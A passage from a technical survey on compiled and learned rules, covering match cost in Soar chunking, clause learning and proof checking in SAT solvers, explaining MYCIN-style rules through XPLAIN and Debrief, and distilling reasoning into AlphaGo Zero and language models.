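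They proved that if the new version uses a rule in the situation where it learned that rule, matching the rule produces no more partial matches than the original reasoning did. This bound is weaker than the one Tambe and colleagues obtained, because the original reasoning may have been slow, but it lets designers keep attributes with several values.

The guarantee covers only the original situation, so a rule that applies in a new one may keep Soar from finding a faster method. Kim and Rosenbloom compare this to the water-jar effect in people. The proof also leaves out features of Soar that can make learned rules over-general. The guarantee limits the cost of each rule separately, so the costs of many rules can still add up.

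The proof is about the number of partial matches, so Kim and Rosenbloom also measured run times on three kinds of task known to produce expensive rules. On grid problems, ordinary explanation-based learning made Soar eight times slower than it was without learning when routes had six steps, and about eighty times slower when they had seven. The bounded version took less than half as long as Soar without learning in both cases. In placing three queens on a 16-square board, ordinary learning made Soar more than ten times slower, while the bounded version made it three to four times faster. With four queens, ordinary learning ran out of memory after producing more than eight million partial matches for one rule.

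These tests show that the bound can make a large difference, but they cover few tasks. In his thesis, Kim (1996) limits his conclusion about run times to the domains he investigated. The bounded rules are also more specific because they include the reasons for choosing each move. A system would therefore need more of them, and Kim and Rosenbloom had not established how many more. The nested conditions are also hard for people to read.

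### Matching more than 100,000 rules

Neither approach prevents the average growth effect. In Tambe and colleagues' grid task, each of the 142 narrow chunks took little time to match, but together they more than doubled the time per action. Tambe's group hoped parallel computers could offset the slowdown. Doorenbos instead looked for a way to make Rete handle large numbers of rules on an ordinary computer.

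He used seven Soar programs, most of which other researchers had written for their own purposes. They included programs for assembling circuit boards, scheduling work in a windshield factory and classifying aircraft from radar images. Each program solved randomly generated problems until it had learned between 105,015 and 154,251 rules. An earlier paper by Doorenbos, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), had described the 113,938 rules of one program, Dispatcher, as the most any AI system had ever learned. Dispatcher worked out how to send messages to the right people in an organization.

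Learning adds rules to a program and also changes its behaviour, and either could affect the time it spends on matching. To isolate the effect of the added rules, Doorenbos recorded 100,000 changes to each program's working memory and replayed them with different numbers of rules. As the number of rules grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the time Rete took to process each change increased about tenfold in every program.

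Earlier studies had suggested this would not happen. In hand-written programs with about 100 to 1,000 rules, a new fact typically matched a condition in only 20 or 30 of them, however large the program was. In Doorenbos's programs, a new fact matched a condition in about 10,000 of the 100,000 rules on average, and Rete had to do some work for each one.

Most of this work produced no matches. Suppose a program has learned 10,000 rules for different circuit boards, and one of the last conditions in each rule is that the robot's hand is empty. When the hand becomes empty, Rete looks in all 10,000 rules for partial matches to combine with that fact. Nearly all the rules have none, because only one board is on the table.

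Doorenbos added two changes to avoid such checks:

- Right unlinking disconnects a condition from new facts while there are no partial matches for the conditions before it. In the example, Rete would skip the rules for all the absent boards.
- Left unlinking disconnects a condition from new partial matches while no fact in working memory fits that condition.

Rete cannot disconnect the same condition from both sides, because it would then miss the changes that should reconnect it. Using one kind of unlinking can therefore interfere with the other. In *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (1994), Doorenbos gave a method for combining them and proved that it minimizes this interference.

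With 100,000 rules, the new matcher, Rete/UL, was about 100 times faster than ordinary Rete. It eliminated the steady slowdown in six of the seven programs and greatly reduced it in the seventh. Doorenbos compared the programs' overall performance before and after learning, and Rete/UL reduced or eliminated the utility problem in all seven. Much of the slowdown from learning many rules therefore came from the way Rete handled them, and a program could avoid it without learning fewer rules.

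One of the programs, SCA-Fixed, went on to learn more than a million rules without a significant increase in match cost. It was probably a favourable case, because SCA-Fixed learned to classify examples by their features and always considered the features in the same order, so many of its rules could share conditions. None of the other programs learned anywhere near a million rules, so the result may not extend to more varied rules.

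The test problems also came from fairly uniform random distributions. Doorenbos argued that real problems repeat more often, so a program would learn rules more slowly and matching time would probably rise more slowly too. But he could not rule out that some kinds of problem would fill working memory with facts that took unusually long to match. He increased only the number of rules, not the number of facts, and all the programs ran in Soar with everything in main memory.

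Rete/UL does not stop a single chunk from producing millions of partial matches, so a system may need both a faster matcher and a limit on the work needed to match each rule. Kim and Rosenbloom expected that they could combine their bounded rules with Doorenbos's improvements, but these rules are structured differently from ordinary chunks, and Kim and Rosenbloom had not yet analyzed how large numbers of them would affect the matcher.

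## Learned clauses in SAT solvers

A SAT solver learns a new rule every time it reaches a dead end, which can happen many thousands of times on a single problem. It deletes many of these rules before it finishes the problem. The method, called conflict-driven clause learning, dates from the mid-1990s. The survey *What we can learn from conflicts in propositional satisfiability* relates it to earlier work on explaining failures, including in constraint satisfaction, where a program chooses values for variables subject to restrictions. Engineers now use these solvers to verify circuits, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems.

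### Clauses and unit propagation

The formula that a SAT solver tries to satisfy is usually a list of clauses. Each clause contains one or more literals, which are variables or negated variables, and at least one of them has to be true. Iser and Schreiber (2026), in *Practical SAT Solving*, use this example, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. $A \lor B$
2. $B \lor C$
3. $\lnot A \lor \lnot X \lor Y$
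4. $\lnot A \lor X \lor Z$
5. $\lnot A \lor \lnot Y \lor Z$
6. $\lnot A \lor X \lor \lnot Z$
7. $\lnot A \lor \lnot Y \lor \lnot Z$

The solver picks a variable, guesses its value and works out what follows. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true, so the solver sets it. This step is called unit propagation, and it makes each clause work like several production rules. For example, clause 3 sets *Y* to true if *A* and *X* are true, and sets *X* to false if *A* is true and *Y* is false.

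### From a conflict to a clause

Suppose the solver guesses that *A*, *B* and *C* are true. Nothing follows from these guesses, so it also guesses that *X* is true. Clause 3 then makes *Y* true, and clause 5 makes *Z* true. Now every literal in clause 7 is false, which is a conflict.

To find the cause, the solver starts from clause 7 and looks up why it had set *Z* to true. The reason was clause 5. It combines the two clauses by resolution:

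$$
\frac{\lnot A\lor\lnot Y\lor\lnot Z\qquad\lnot A\lor\lnot Y\lor Z}{\lnot A\lor\lnot Y}
$$

The result follows from the original formula. If *A* and *Y* were both true, clause 5 would require *Z* to be true and clause 7 would require it to be false.

The solver stops here because only one literal in the new clause, ¬*Y*, depends on the latest guess. Another resolution step, with clause 3, would give $\lnot A\lor\lnot X$, which is equally valid, but *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) reports that stopping at the first possible point is thought to work best.

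The solver adds the new clause to its list and returns to the guess about *A*, because the conflict did not depend on *B* or *C*. The new clause makes *Y* false, and clause 3 then makes *X* false. Clauses 4 and 6 now require *Z* to be both true and false. This second conflict depends only on *A*, so the solver learns that *A* is false. Clause 1 makes *B* true, and every clause is satisfied.

The solver needed two conflicts. A program that only undid its most recent guess would have needed six, because it would have reached the same two dead ends for each of the three allowed combinations of *B* and *C*. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) shows that the difference between clause learning and plain backtracking can be exponential on some formulas, for a solver that never deletes a clause.

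### Explaining a failure

Kambhampati (1996), in *Formalizing Dependency Directed Backtracking and Explanation Based Learning in Refinement Search*, showed that explanation-based learning and intelligent backtracking share a common basis, since both explain why a search failed and regress that explanation to earlier points in the search. Intelligent backtracking uses it to decide how far to go back, while explanation-based learning stores it for later use.

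A SAT solver learns clauses much as explanation-based generalization learns rules. The formula is the domain theory, the conflict is the training example, and resolution plays the role of regression. The solver keeps only the conditions that the explanation depends on. In the example, the four guesses are consistent with 4 of the 64 possible assignments, while the learned clause rules out 16.

But the solver does not replace names with variables that could stand for other things. The clause is about this *A* and this *Y*, and the same letters could mean something else in another formula. The learned clause remains valid if someone adds clauses to the formula, but may not if someone removes one.

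*Planning Graph as a (Dynamic) CSP* (Kambhampati, 2011) shows where this restriction comes from. Kambhampati added both techniques to Graphplan, a planner that works backwards from its goals one time step at a time. In his example, Graphplan must choose actions for six goals at one step. Two actions could achieve the fourth goal, but one clashes with the action chosen for the first goal and the other with the action chosen for the second. The improved planner goes straight back to the second goal, since a different action for the third would not help. The only alternative for the second goal then clashes with the only action for the third. The planner records that the first four goals cannot be achieved together at that step. The original Graphplan would have recorded all six goals, and that record would apply only if exactly those six came up again.

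The complete explanation also includes the facts about which actions clash. Kambhampati leaves them out because they stay true while the planner works on this problem. This keeps the record short but makes it valid only for that problem.

A planner can learn more general rules from its failures if it keeps facts about how the problem started as conditions. *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, a tutorial slide, includes a rule from a 1995 planner by Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu. The rule rejects rolling an object to make it cylindrical if the object has to be polished and was not polished at the start. The rule covers any object, and it can apply in other problems because it tests their starting conditions.

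### The cost of remembering

Every stored clause takes up memory and can slow unit propagation, the solver's equivalent of matching rules. Kambhampati's planner had a similar cost, since it had to check its goals against the stored failures. On one problem about moving cargo by rocket, he measured how long four versions took:

| Version of Graphplan | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stores each failed set of goals whole | 19.4 |
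| Stores nothing | 16.5 |
| Backtracks intelligently, stores nothing | 2.4 |
| Backtracks intelligently, stores explained failures | 0.8 |

The original planner spent 11.7 of its 19.4 minutes checking stored failures, so it would have been faster on this problem without storing any. With explanations, the average record shrank from 24 goals to 8.5 and identified 82 later failures instead of about 3. Storing failures was worthwhile only when the planner could determine which goals mattered. In the blocks world, most of the goals at each step depended on one another, so explanations could remove fewer goals from each record, and the whole method was less than twice as fast.

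In *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*, Bayardo and Schrag (1997) found the same trade-off in an early clause-learning solver. Keeping every clause added too much overhead, so they tried two limits. One kept only clauses with at most three or four variables. The other also allowed longer clauses, but dropped each one once more than three or four of its variables had changed value since the solver learned it. On a hard circuit-diagnosis problem, raising the size limit from three to four made the search smaller but the solver slower. Higher limits generally added too much overhead to be useful.

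Learned clauses can increase the amount of search as well as slow propagation. Krüger and colleagues ran the solver Glucose on each formula and recorded every clause it learned. They then added random samples of these clauses to the formula and ran Glucose again from the beginning. For a surprising number of formulas, the average run became dramatically slower, although every added clause was correct and the samples were small enough to keep propagation fast. The number of conflicts also rose, which shows that the solver was searching more. Run times formed several clusters, with a few extremely long runs. An added clause changes what the solver propagates and therefore which conflicts it reaches next, and this can evidently lead it into a worse part of the search. Real solvers do not keep clauses at random, however, so the experiment probably overstates the harm in ordinary use.

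### Which clauses to delete

Modern solvers rank learned clauses and periodically delete the ones that look least useful, rather than setting a fixed limit on clause length. The most common measure is literal block distance, the number of guesses on which a clause's literals depend. Solvers treat a low distance as a sign of a useful clause. In the example, *A* was the first guess and *Y* followed from the fourth, so $\lnot A\lor\lnot Y$ has a distance of 2. A clause of twenty literals can also have a distance of 2, if the solver set all their variables as a result of two guesses.

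*Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two widely used solvers choose which learned clauses to keep. Kissat sorts clauses into three groups by their distance. It keeps clauses in the lowest group if it has used them within a long period, and those in the middle group only if it has used them recently. All other clauses are candidates for deletion, and Kissat deletes those with the highest distance first. The first deletion comes after 1,000 conflicts, the second after about 1,400 more and the third after another 1,700, so the store can grow slowly on hard problems. MiniSat, an older solver, gives each clause an activity score that rises when the clause helps to explain a conflict. All scores shrink by a constant factor after each conflict.

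Other solvers combine these ideas. Xorcle, the solver in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026), lets a clause go unused for 16 rounds of deletion if its distance is 2, 4 rounds if it is 4, and one round if it is 6. It then deletes half of the clauses that have reached their limit.

These measures are easily computed substitutes for a direct estimate of the time a clause saves, which Minton's formula for PRODIGY required. They can fail. Cai and colleagues found that for circuits that multiply numbers, a clause's distance was almost always the same as its length, so it added no information. They replaced it with a count of recent uses. A clause starts with one point, gains a point whenever the solver uses it, and loses one at regular intervals. The solver deletes only clauses with no points, starting with the longest.

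On 60 multiplier problems, this raised the number Kissat solved within 10,000 seconds from 56 to 60. It also cut the average time by about 40%, counting each unsolved problem as 20,000 seconds. MiniSat solved 29, nearly twice as many as before. Cai and colleagues used these same 60 problems to choose the interval for removing points, but Kissat improved with all four intervals they tried. Using only the count or only the length did no better than Kissat's original method. On general problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, Kissat improved only slightly, from 297 solved to 301. Kissat's existing policy is therefore hard to improve on outside the kinds of problem where literal block distance works poorly.

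### Current solvers

The annual SAT Competition shows how well solvers that use these methods perform. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-threaded solver solved 327 of 400 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The next year's winner solved 276 of the 2026 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). It combined Kissat with a tool that detects symmetries in the formula, so the result does not measure clause learning alone. The parallel solver Mallob solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores and 301 within 200 seconds on 800 cores.

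Parallel solvers run many searches at once and share the clauses they learn. This is safe because each clause follows from the formula, whichever search produced it. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) describes a search for small number systems that obey the usual laws of arithmetic but violate Wilkie's identity. A single-threaded solver had not finished the eleven-element case after four days, but two parallel solvers proved that no such system of that size exists.

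### Checking the learned clauses

If a solver finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it against the clauses. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because a bug that made the solver skip part of the search could produce the same answer. Solvers therefore write a proof log, which lists the learned clauses in order. It ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

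A separate program checks each learned clause by assuming the opposite. To confirm $\lnot A\lor\lnot Y$, it assumes that *A* and *Y* are both true. Clause 5 then makes *Z* true, which violates clause 7, so the learned clause follows. The check requires no guesses and does not depend on how the solver found the clause.

In the older DRAT format, the checker has to find clauses 5 and 7 itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, which adds hints that point to them. LRAT checkers can be simple enough for researchers to prove them correct. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) states that checking a DRAT proof usually takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. By 2025, Codel and colleagues considered DRAT checking time roughly similar to solving time, and LRAT checking much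 faster. That year's SAT Competition allowed the checker nine times as long as the solver and counted a problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, require certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in the main track.

One of the largest cases is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the positive integers can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same colour. In 2016, Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers to prove that this is impossible for the integers up to 7,825. They split the problem into many smaller ones by fixing some of the variables, then solved each separately. Storing every proof would have taken an enormous amount of space, so they published a compact certificate from which others can regenerate the proofs. According to *Tournaments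 not inducible by five voters* (2026), regenerating them takes about 13,000 core-hours and checking them about 16,000, which together is more than three years on a single core.

Researchers have found several ways to deal with the size of such proofs:

- In a search for Ramsey numbers, *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) reports splitting a subproblem again whenever its proof would exceed 7 GiB, so that the checker needed no more than 4 GiB of memory.
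- For a proof about hexagons in sets of 30 points, *Happy Ending* (2024) describes sending each step to a verified checker while the solver was still running. This added little time and left no large files to store.
- *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* describes checking each proof, deleting it and publishing only a short digital fingerprint. Anyone who wants to check the proof again has to run the solver again.

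Checking is harder to combine with parallel solving. A version of Mallob that checked its proofs as it ran did significantly worse in the 2026 competition, although it also used a different underlying solver. SAtRes, the group behind Mallob, has since presented a format that lets many processors write and check parts of a proof at the same time.

A checked proof confirms only that the formula has no solution. The checker cannot detect errors in the translation of the original problem into clauses. For the hexagon proof, the researchers also had to verify their simplifications of the formula and confirm that their subproblems covered every case.

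### Why clause learning works so well here

The formula is an exact and complete theory of the solver's problem. A learned clause cannot be over-general the way a Soar chunk can, because resolution keeps every literal on which the conclusion depends. It also cannot go out of date, because the formula does not change while the solver runs.

Testing a clause also takes little computation. It contains no variables that could stand for different objects, so it cannot match in thousands of ways, as chunks that slow a system down can. The solver only has to check which of the clause's literals are true, false or not yet set.

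Learned clauses have the same form as the original ones, so the solver can use them in propagation and in explaining later conflicts without a separate mechanism. It can also delete any of them without risking a wrong answer, because it keeps the original formula, though a poor choice of what to delete can slow the search.

The time needed to check a proof depends heavily on the task. In MaxSAT, a related problem, the solver has to find the best assignment according to some objective, so its proof must also show that no better one exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that writing the proof added 19% to the solving time in the median case, but that checking it took about 43 times as long as solving. The checking had not yet been optimized, and the paper describes it as too slow for practical use.

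## Finding the reasons behind a compiled rule

A SAT solver's proof log lets anyone check why a learned clause holds. Most compiled rules come without such a record, so someone who wants to know the reason for a rule has to look elsewhere. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s with handwritten rules.

### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN was a Stanford program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. One of its rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and three months later he wrote an essay asking why this rule was so difficult to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

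In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey supplies the steps missing from MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children. Tetracycline binds to growing bone, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours a child's teeth. Doctors consider this change to the body undesirable, so they avoid the drug. MYCIN gave good advice without containing any of these steps.

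The omission became a problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN could already partly explain its reasoning. Whenever it asked a question, the user could type "why" to see which rule would use the answer and what that rule would establish. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The user typed "why" three times and learned that the answer would help to show whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then whether the patient had received steroids, and finally which bacteria were causing the meningitis. MYCIN could not explain why steroids make *E. coli* a likely cause. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

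Some conditions also had a hidden purpose. One rule tests whether the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age test is there to keep MYCIN from asking whether children are alcoholics, since the rule's authors assumed they are not. It is not evidence about the infection. The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead, since it often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a rule for choosing carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside that leaves out the reason for the combination, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

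A reason can satisfy the person who asked for it, and help them remember a rule, even if it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

There is also no natural limit to how much an explanation should include. Each step in the reasoning behind the tetracycline rule can itself be explained, down to the chemistry of chelation, but most people are satisfied once they know about the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey concluded that a good explanation connects a rule to something the listener already understands. He wrote a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection. For example, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms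 from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

The rules were also hard to revise because the reasons behind them were missing. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people who hadn't written the rules had difficulty changing them. When he and his colleagues reorganized the rules for a new program, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the rules' authors to work out what the rules were for.

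A doctor who knows the reason for a rule can also tell when to break it. If an infection might kill a child, treating it with tetracycline may be worth staining the child's teeth. In another case, a form of meningitis usually caught in California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. Someone who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN could not, because it had only its rules.

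No program learned these rules, and it is debatable whether they were compiled. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. He concluded that most of the people who wrote the rules had not condensed reasoning they had once worked through. The rules were shortcuts that had developed in practice, where the intermediate steps are the same for nearly every patient. By contrast, Soar learns each chunk from a particular piece of reasoning, so the chunk has a definite origin.

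### How compilation hides reasoning

The tetracycline rule suggests a more general argument:

1. While a system deliberates, it goes through intermediate states that an observer can record, such as subgoals, predictions and comparisons.
2. A compiled rule goes straight from its conditions to the result and skips these states.
3. The goals and beliefs that justified the action appeared in the skipped states.
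4. A record of the system's behaviour after compilation therefore no longer shows why the action was justified.

When the parcel robot searches, its log shows that it compared doors and found the one that led to the addressee. Once it has a rule, the log shows only that it was holding a parcel outside that door and went in. People similarly stop mentioning instructions as they become skilled.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the system. Soar keeps the goals and notes of a substate in working memory, where people can see them. But if part of the reasoning lies in the order of the rules, as it sometimes did in MYCIN, that part may not appear in any intermediate state. The second premise fits Soar better than ACT-R, which merges only two rules at a time and so leaves some intermediate steps visible for longer.

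The third premise is too strong, because a rule's conditions can preserve part of the reason. A chunk that recommends lifting any parcel under 7 kilograms still tests the weight. It has lost only the intermediate conclusion that such a parcel is light.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the record of behaviour. There may be other ways to find the reasons. Someone may have saved the reasoning when the rule was made, the system may be able to repeat it, or tests may show what the decision depends on. Researchers have tried all three methods.

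### Saving the derivation

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared programs like MYCIN to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer needs the reasons to write the program, but the program runs without them. Swartout therefore had a second program, XPLAIN, write the advice program and record how it did so.

He tested this on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. An older version produced explanations by translating its code into English. These showed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, "why" questions were one of the main kinds they asked. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The reason was that the patient was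 about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

XPLAIN starts with a model of causes and effects and a set of general methods. In the model, for example, digitalis, high calcium and low potassium all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. One of the methods is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers.

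XPLAIN then writes the program as follows:

1. It begins with the goal of administering digitalis and divides this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning.
2. It finds the general method for that goal and searches the causal model for conditions that fit. It finds high calcium and low potassium.
3. It writes a separate step for each condition, such as reducing the dose if potassium is low.
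4. It continues until every step is a basic operation, and it saves the whole tree of goals together with the facts and methods it used.

If a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds that step in the tree and explains the danger to the heart. If the doctor then asks about calcium, it gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity to potassium.

Having to derive each step also exposed an error in the old program. It reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, because the disease was thought to make them more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to derive this step, myxedema did not meet the method's requirement that the two effects add together. He found in the medical literature that the disease makes the kidneys remove digitalis more slowly, so the drug accumulates. The program should have accounted for this when calculating how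 quickly the body gets rid of the drug.

XPLAIN can justify only what it derived. It can translate handwritten parts of a program into English but cannot give reasons for them. It also could not explain the requirement that effects add up, although that requirement is medical. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it, and someone first had to write the causal model and the methods. He argued that recovering the reasons from a finished program would take the same knowledge and would also be ambiguous, since more than one derivation might fit.

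When one of its methods changed, XPLAIN wrote a new program and discarded the old one, so it could not explain to a returning user why its advice had changed. Swartout suggested keeping old versions and recording how they differed. Clancey later came to a similar view about justifications in general. He had thought of them as objective proof that a rule was correct, but by 1993 he thought they should record what had been wrong with the previous version and how people had used it.

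Soar's *explain* command can record the rule firings that led to a chunk, which is a rule Soar has learned by itself, and let a person go through them one at a time. The documentation demonstrates this with a chunk that controls a robot arm. The chunk sends a command to move the gripper above a block when the agent has decided to pick up that block, the block has nothing on top of it, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else.

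The record traces this chunk to five rule firings. The last one sent the command because the agent had selected an operator for moving the gripper. For each condition, the record shows which firing created the matching fact, or that the fact came from outside the substate. A person can therefore find the firing that proposed the operator and see that it tested whether the gripper was raised and empty. The other three firings only copied information into the substate, such as which block the agent wanted. Soar's *visualize* command draws these connections as a graph. It can also show how Soar determined which variables refer to the same object.

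Recording is off by default, so there may be no record of a chunk if nobody turned it on before Soar learned the chunk. The overhead is small enough that the developers often record every chunk while debugging. A planned feature, not yet available, would show where a limit on a value came from, such as the requirement that a parcel weigh less than 7 kilograms.

The record also goes back only as far as the rules the designer wrote. It shows that a rule required the gripper to be raised, but not why. Presumably a lowered gripper might knock over other blocks, but that reason, like the effect of tetracycline on teeth, is not represented in the system.

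### Making the agent reason again

If nobody saved the derivation, it may be possible to suppress the rule and watch the agent reason without it. The Soar manual uses this test to define a correct chunk. The test can also help explain a chunk, because the agent's goals and intermediate conclusions become visible again.

Finding the reasons behind a compiled rule requires the original reasoning to still be available. Soar and ACT-R both keep the rules from which they learned a new one, but MYCIN stored no reasoning for its rule against giving tetracycline to children. Without that rule, MYCIN would not have worked out the danger to children's teeth and might have recommended the drug for them.

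Even in Soar, the agent may not repeat all of its earlier reasoning. If it has also learned chunks for some of the smaller steps, those chunks will fire in the substate and hide the steps unless a person suppresses them too.

The new reasoning also shows why the agent would act now, which may differ from why it learned the rule. If someone suppressed the office robot's outdated chunk for collecting documents, the robot would look up the printer's current location and go there. This would show that the chunk is out of date, but not why the robot had learned to go to the old room. A saved derivation would show that the robot had recalled the printer's old location.

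Without a saved derivation, a different result can be hard to interpret. The agent's knowledge may have changed, it may have recalled a different fact, or the chunk may have been over-general from the start. If the agent reaches the same result by the same steps, that is good evidence that its present knowledge supports the chunk. It is weaker evidence of how the chunk was learned, because the agent may originally have reached the result in another way.

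### Asking what would have changed the decision

A third approach is to change the situation and see whether the decision changes. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, used this approach in Debrief, which explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots. The pilots were Soar agents in a combat simulator, and Debrief was part of the same system. After a mission, a user could select a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask for the reason.

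In Johnson's example, a pilot on patrol detects an unknown aircraft. A radar plane confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Debrief explains the decision to use weapons in several steps:

1. During the mission, it records each important decision and any facts that have changed since the last one. It stores these as chunks, much as Soar learned to recall the string "gaf".
2. When the user asks about a decision, it reconstructs the situation and lets the pilot decide again in a simulation that is cut off from the aircraft's controls. This confirms that the pilot would make the same choice.
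3. It removes one fact at a time and repeats the decision. If the pilot now chooses something else, the fact mattered.
4. If the fact describes an object with several features, such as the other aircraft, it tests those features in the same way.

Debrief needed seven of these altered simulations to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which of its features mattered. Debrief reported, among other things, that the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception and that it would have flown closer in a slightly different situation. The user could then ask why the pilot believed it had permission to attack. Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, electronic equipment had identified it, and the radar plane had confirmed this.

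Debrief does not need a record of every rule that fired. A typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings, but Debrief stored only several hundred chunks to remember it. Because Debrief looks only at which decision the pilot makes, its method should also work when a single compiled rule makes that decision.

Chunking makes the method faster. The first simulation produces a chunk that recognizes the situations in which the pilot would use its weapons. Debrief cannot read this chunk, because Soar agents cannot read their own rules, but it can change a fact and check whether the chunk still fires. If it does, the fact did not matter and Debrief can skip the simulation. The chunks can also help when a user later asks about a similar decision, although Johnson had not yet measured how well they carried over to other missions.

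The method has several weaknesses. Debrief can test only the facts it recorded, which a designer has to specify in advance. It records the situation just after the pilot chooses an action, when the action may already have changed something. If it has, Debrief must search between the last two recorded situations for one in which the pilot would have made the same choice. Debrief may also miss a decision that depended on something being absent, unless the designer represents the absence explicitly, such as with the value "unknown".

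Removing one fact at a time can also miss reasons when any one of them would be enough. Suppose the pilot would attack if either its own equipment or the radar plane identified the aircraft as hostile, and both had done so. Removing either report alone would leave the decision unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. Debrief would have to remove both at once to show that the pilot needed at least one of them.

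Finally, the method finds the facts a decision depends on but not why they are relevant. Applied to MYCIN, it would show that the program rejects tetracycline for a child of seven and would consider it for a child of nine, but not that the age limit exists because the drug can stain developing teeth.

Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for judging whether the simulated pilots behaved properly. They often wanted to question the beliefs mentioned in an explanation, so Johnson added that ability. Johnson did not report a separate test of how often the explanations were correct.

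### Four questions about one chunk

Someone who asks for the reason behind a compiled rule could be asking at least four questions. The answers can differ, as they do for the chunk that moves the gripper above a block.

A person can tell what the rule does by reading the chunk itself, without knowing its history. If the agent has decided to pick up a clear block, and the gripper is raised, empty and somewhere else, the chunk moves the gripper above the block.

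The saved record shows why Soar learned this chunk. The agent had decided to pick up a block but had no rule that carried out the whole action, so it worked out in a substate that it should first move the gripper. Without a record, a person could suppress the chunk and watch the agent reason again, which would probably give the same answer if nobody had changed the rules since.

**Is the chunk still justified?** Suppose the designer hangs a lamp low over the table and changes the agent's rules so that it checks for obstacles before moving the gripper. The saved record would still show the original reasoning, and the old chunk would still move the gripper without checking. Suppressing the chunk would expose the problem, because the agent would then reason from the new rules and check for the lamp. But if the designer hung the lamp and forgot to change the rules, the agent would repeat its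 old reasoning and reach the same result. To find that error, someone would have to compare the rules with the actual table.

The agent cannot use the *explain* command to give reasons for its own decision, because the command displays its record to a person. If the designer added a program like Debrief, the agent could test its decision and report that it would not have moved the gripper if the gripper had been lowered or holding something. It still could not explain why the gripper had to be raised, so someone would have to ask the designer.

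## Language models that store the results of reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is a kind of deliberation that people can read. This is slow because the model runs its whole network once for every token, so a solution of 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 runs.

Training can store the results of such reasoning in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model answers with less writing or none. The model can also save the results as a note or a program and read it when a similar problem comes up. A person can open, correct or delete a stored note, much as they could a compiled rule. But training spreads each change over a huge number of weights, so there is usually no single part of the network to remove as "the rule".

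### Training on the results of deliberation

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes an early success, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network estimated how promising each move was. Before every move, the program used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search usually ranked the moves better than the network had. The program then trained the network to predict the search's ranking, which gave later searches better guidance. After training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, while the full program had 5,185, a difference at which the network alone would almost never beat the full program. AlphaGo Zero kept searching and used what it had stored to search better, whereas Soar stops deliberating once a chunk settles a decision.

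Yu and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with language models in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a model use slower methods, such as rephrasing a question before answering it, and kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on. They then trained the model to give those answers immediately. This worked for several methods, but not for ordinary step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics. Agreement is also a weak check, because a model can make the same mistake on every attempt.

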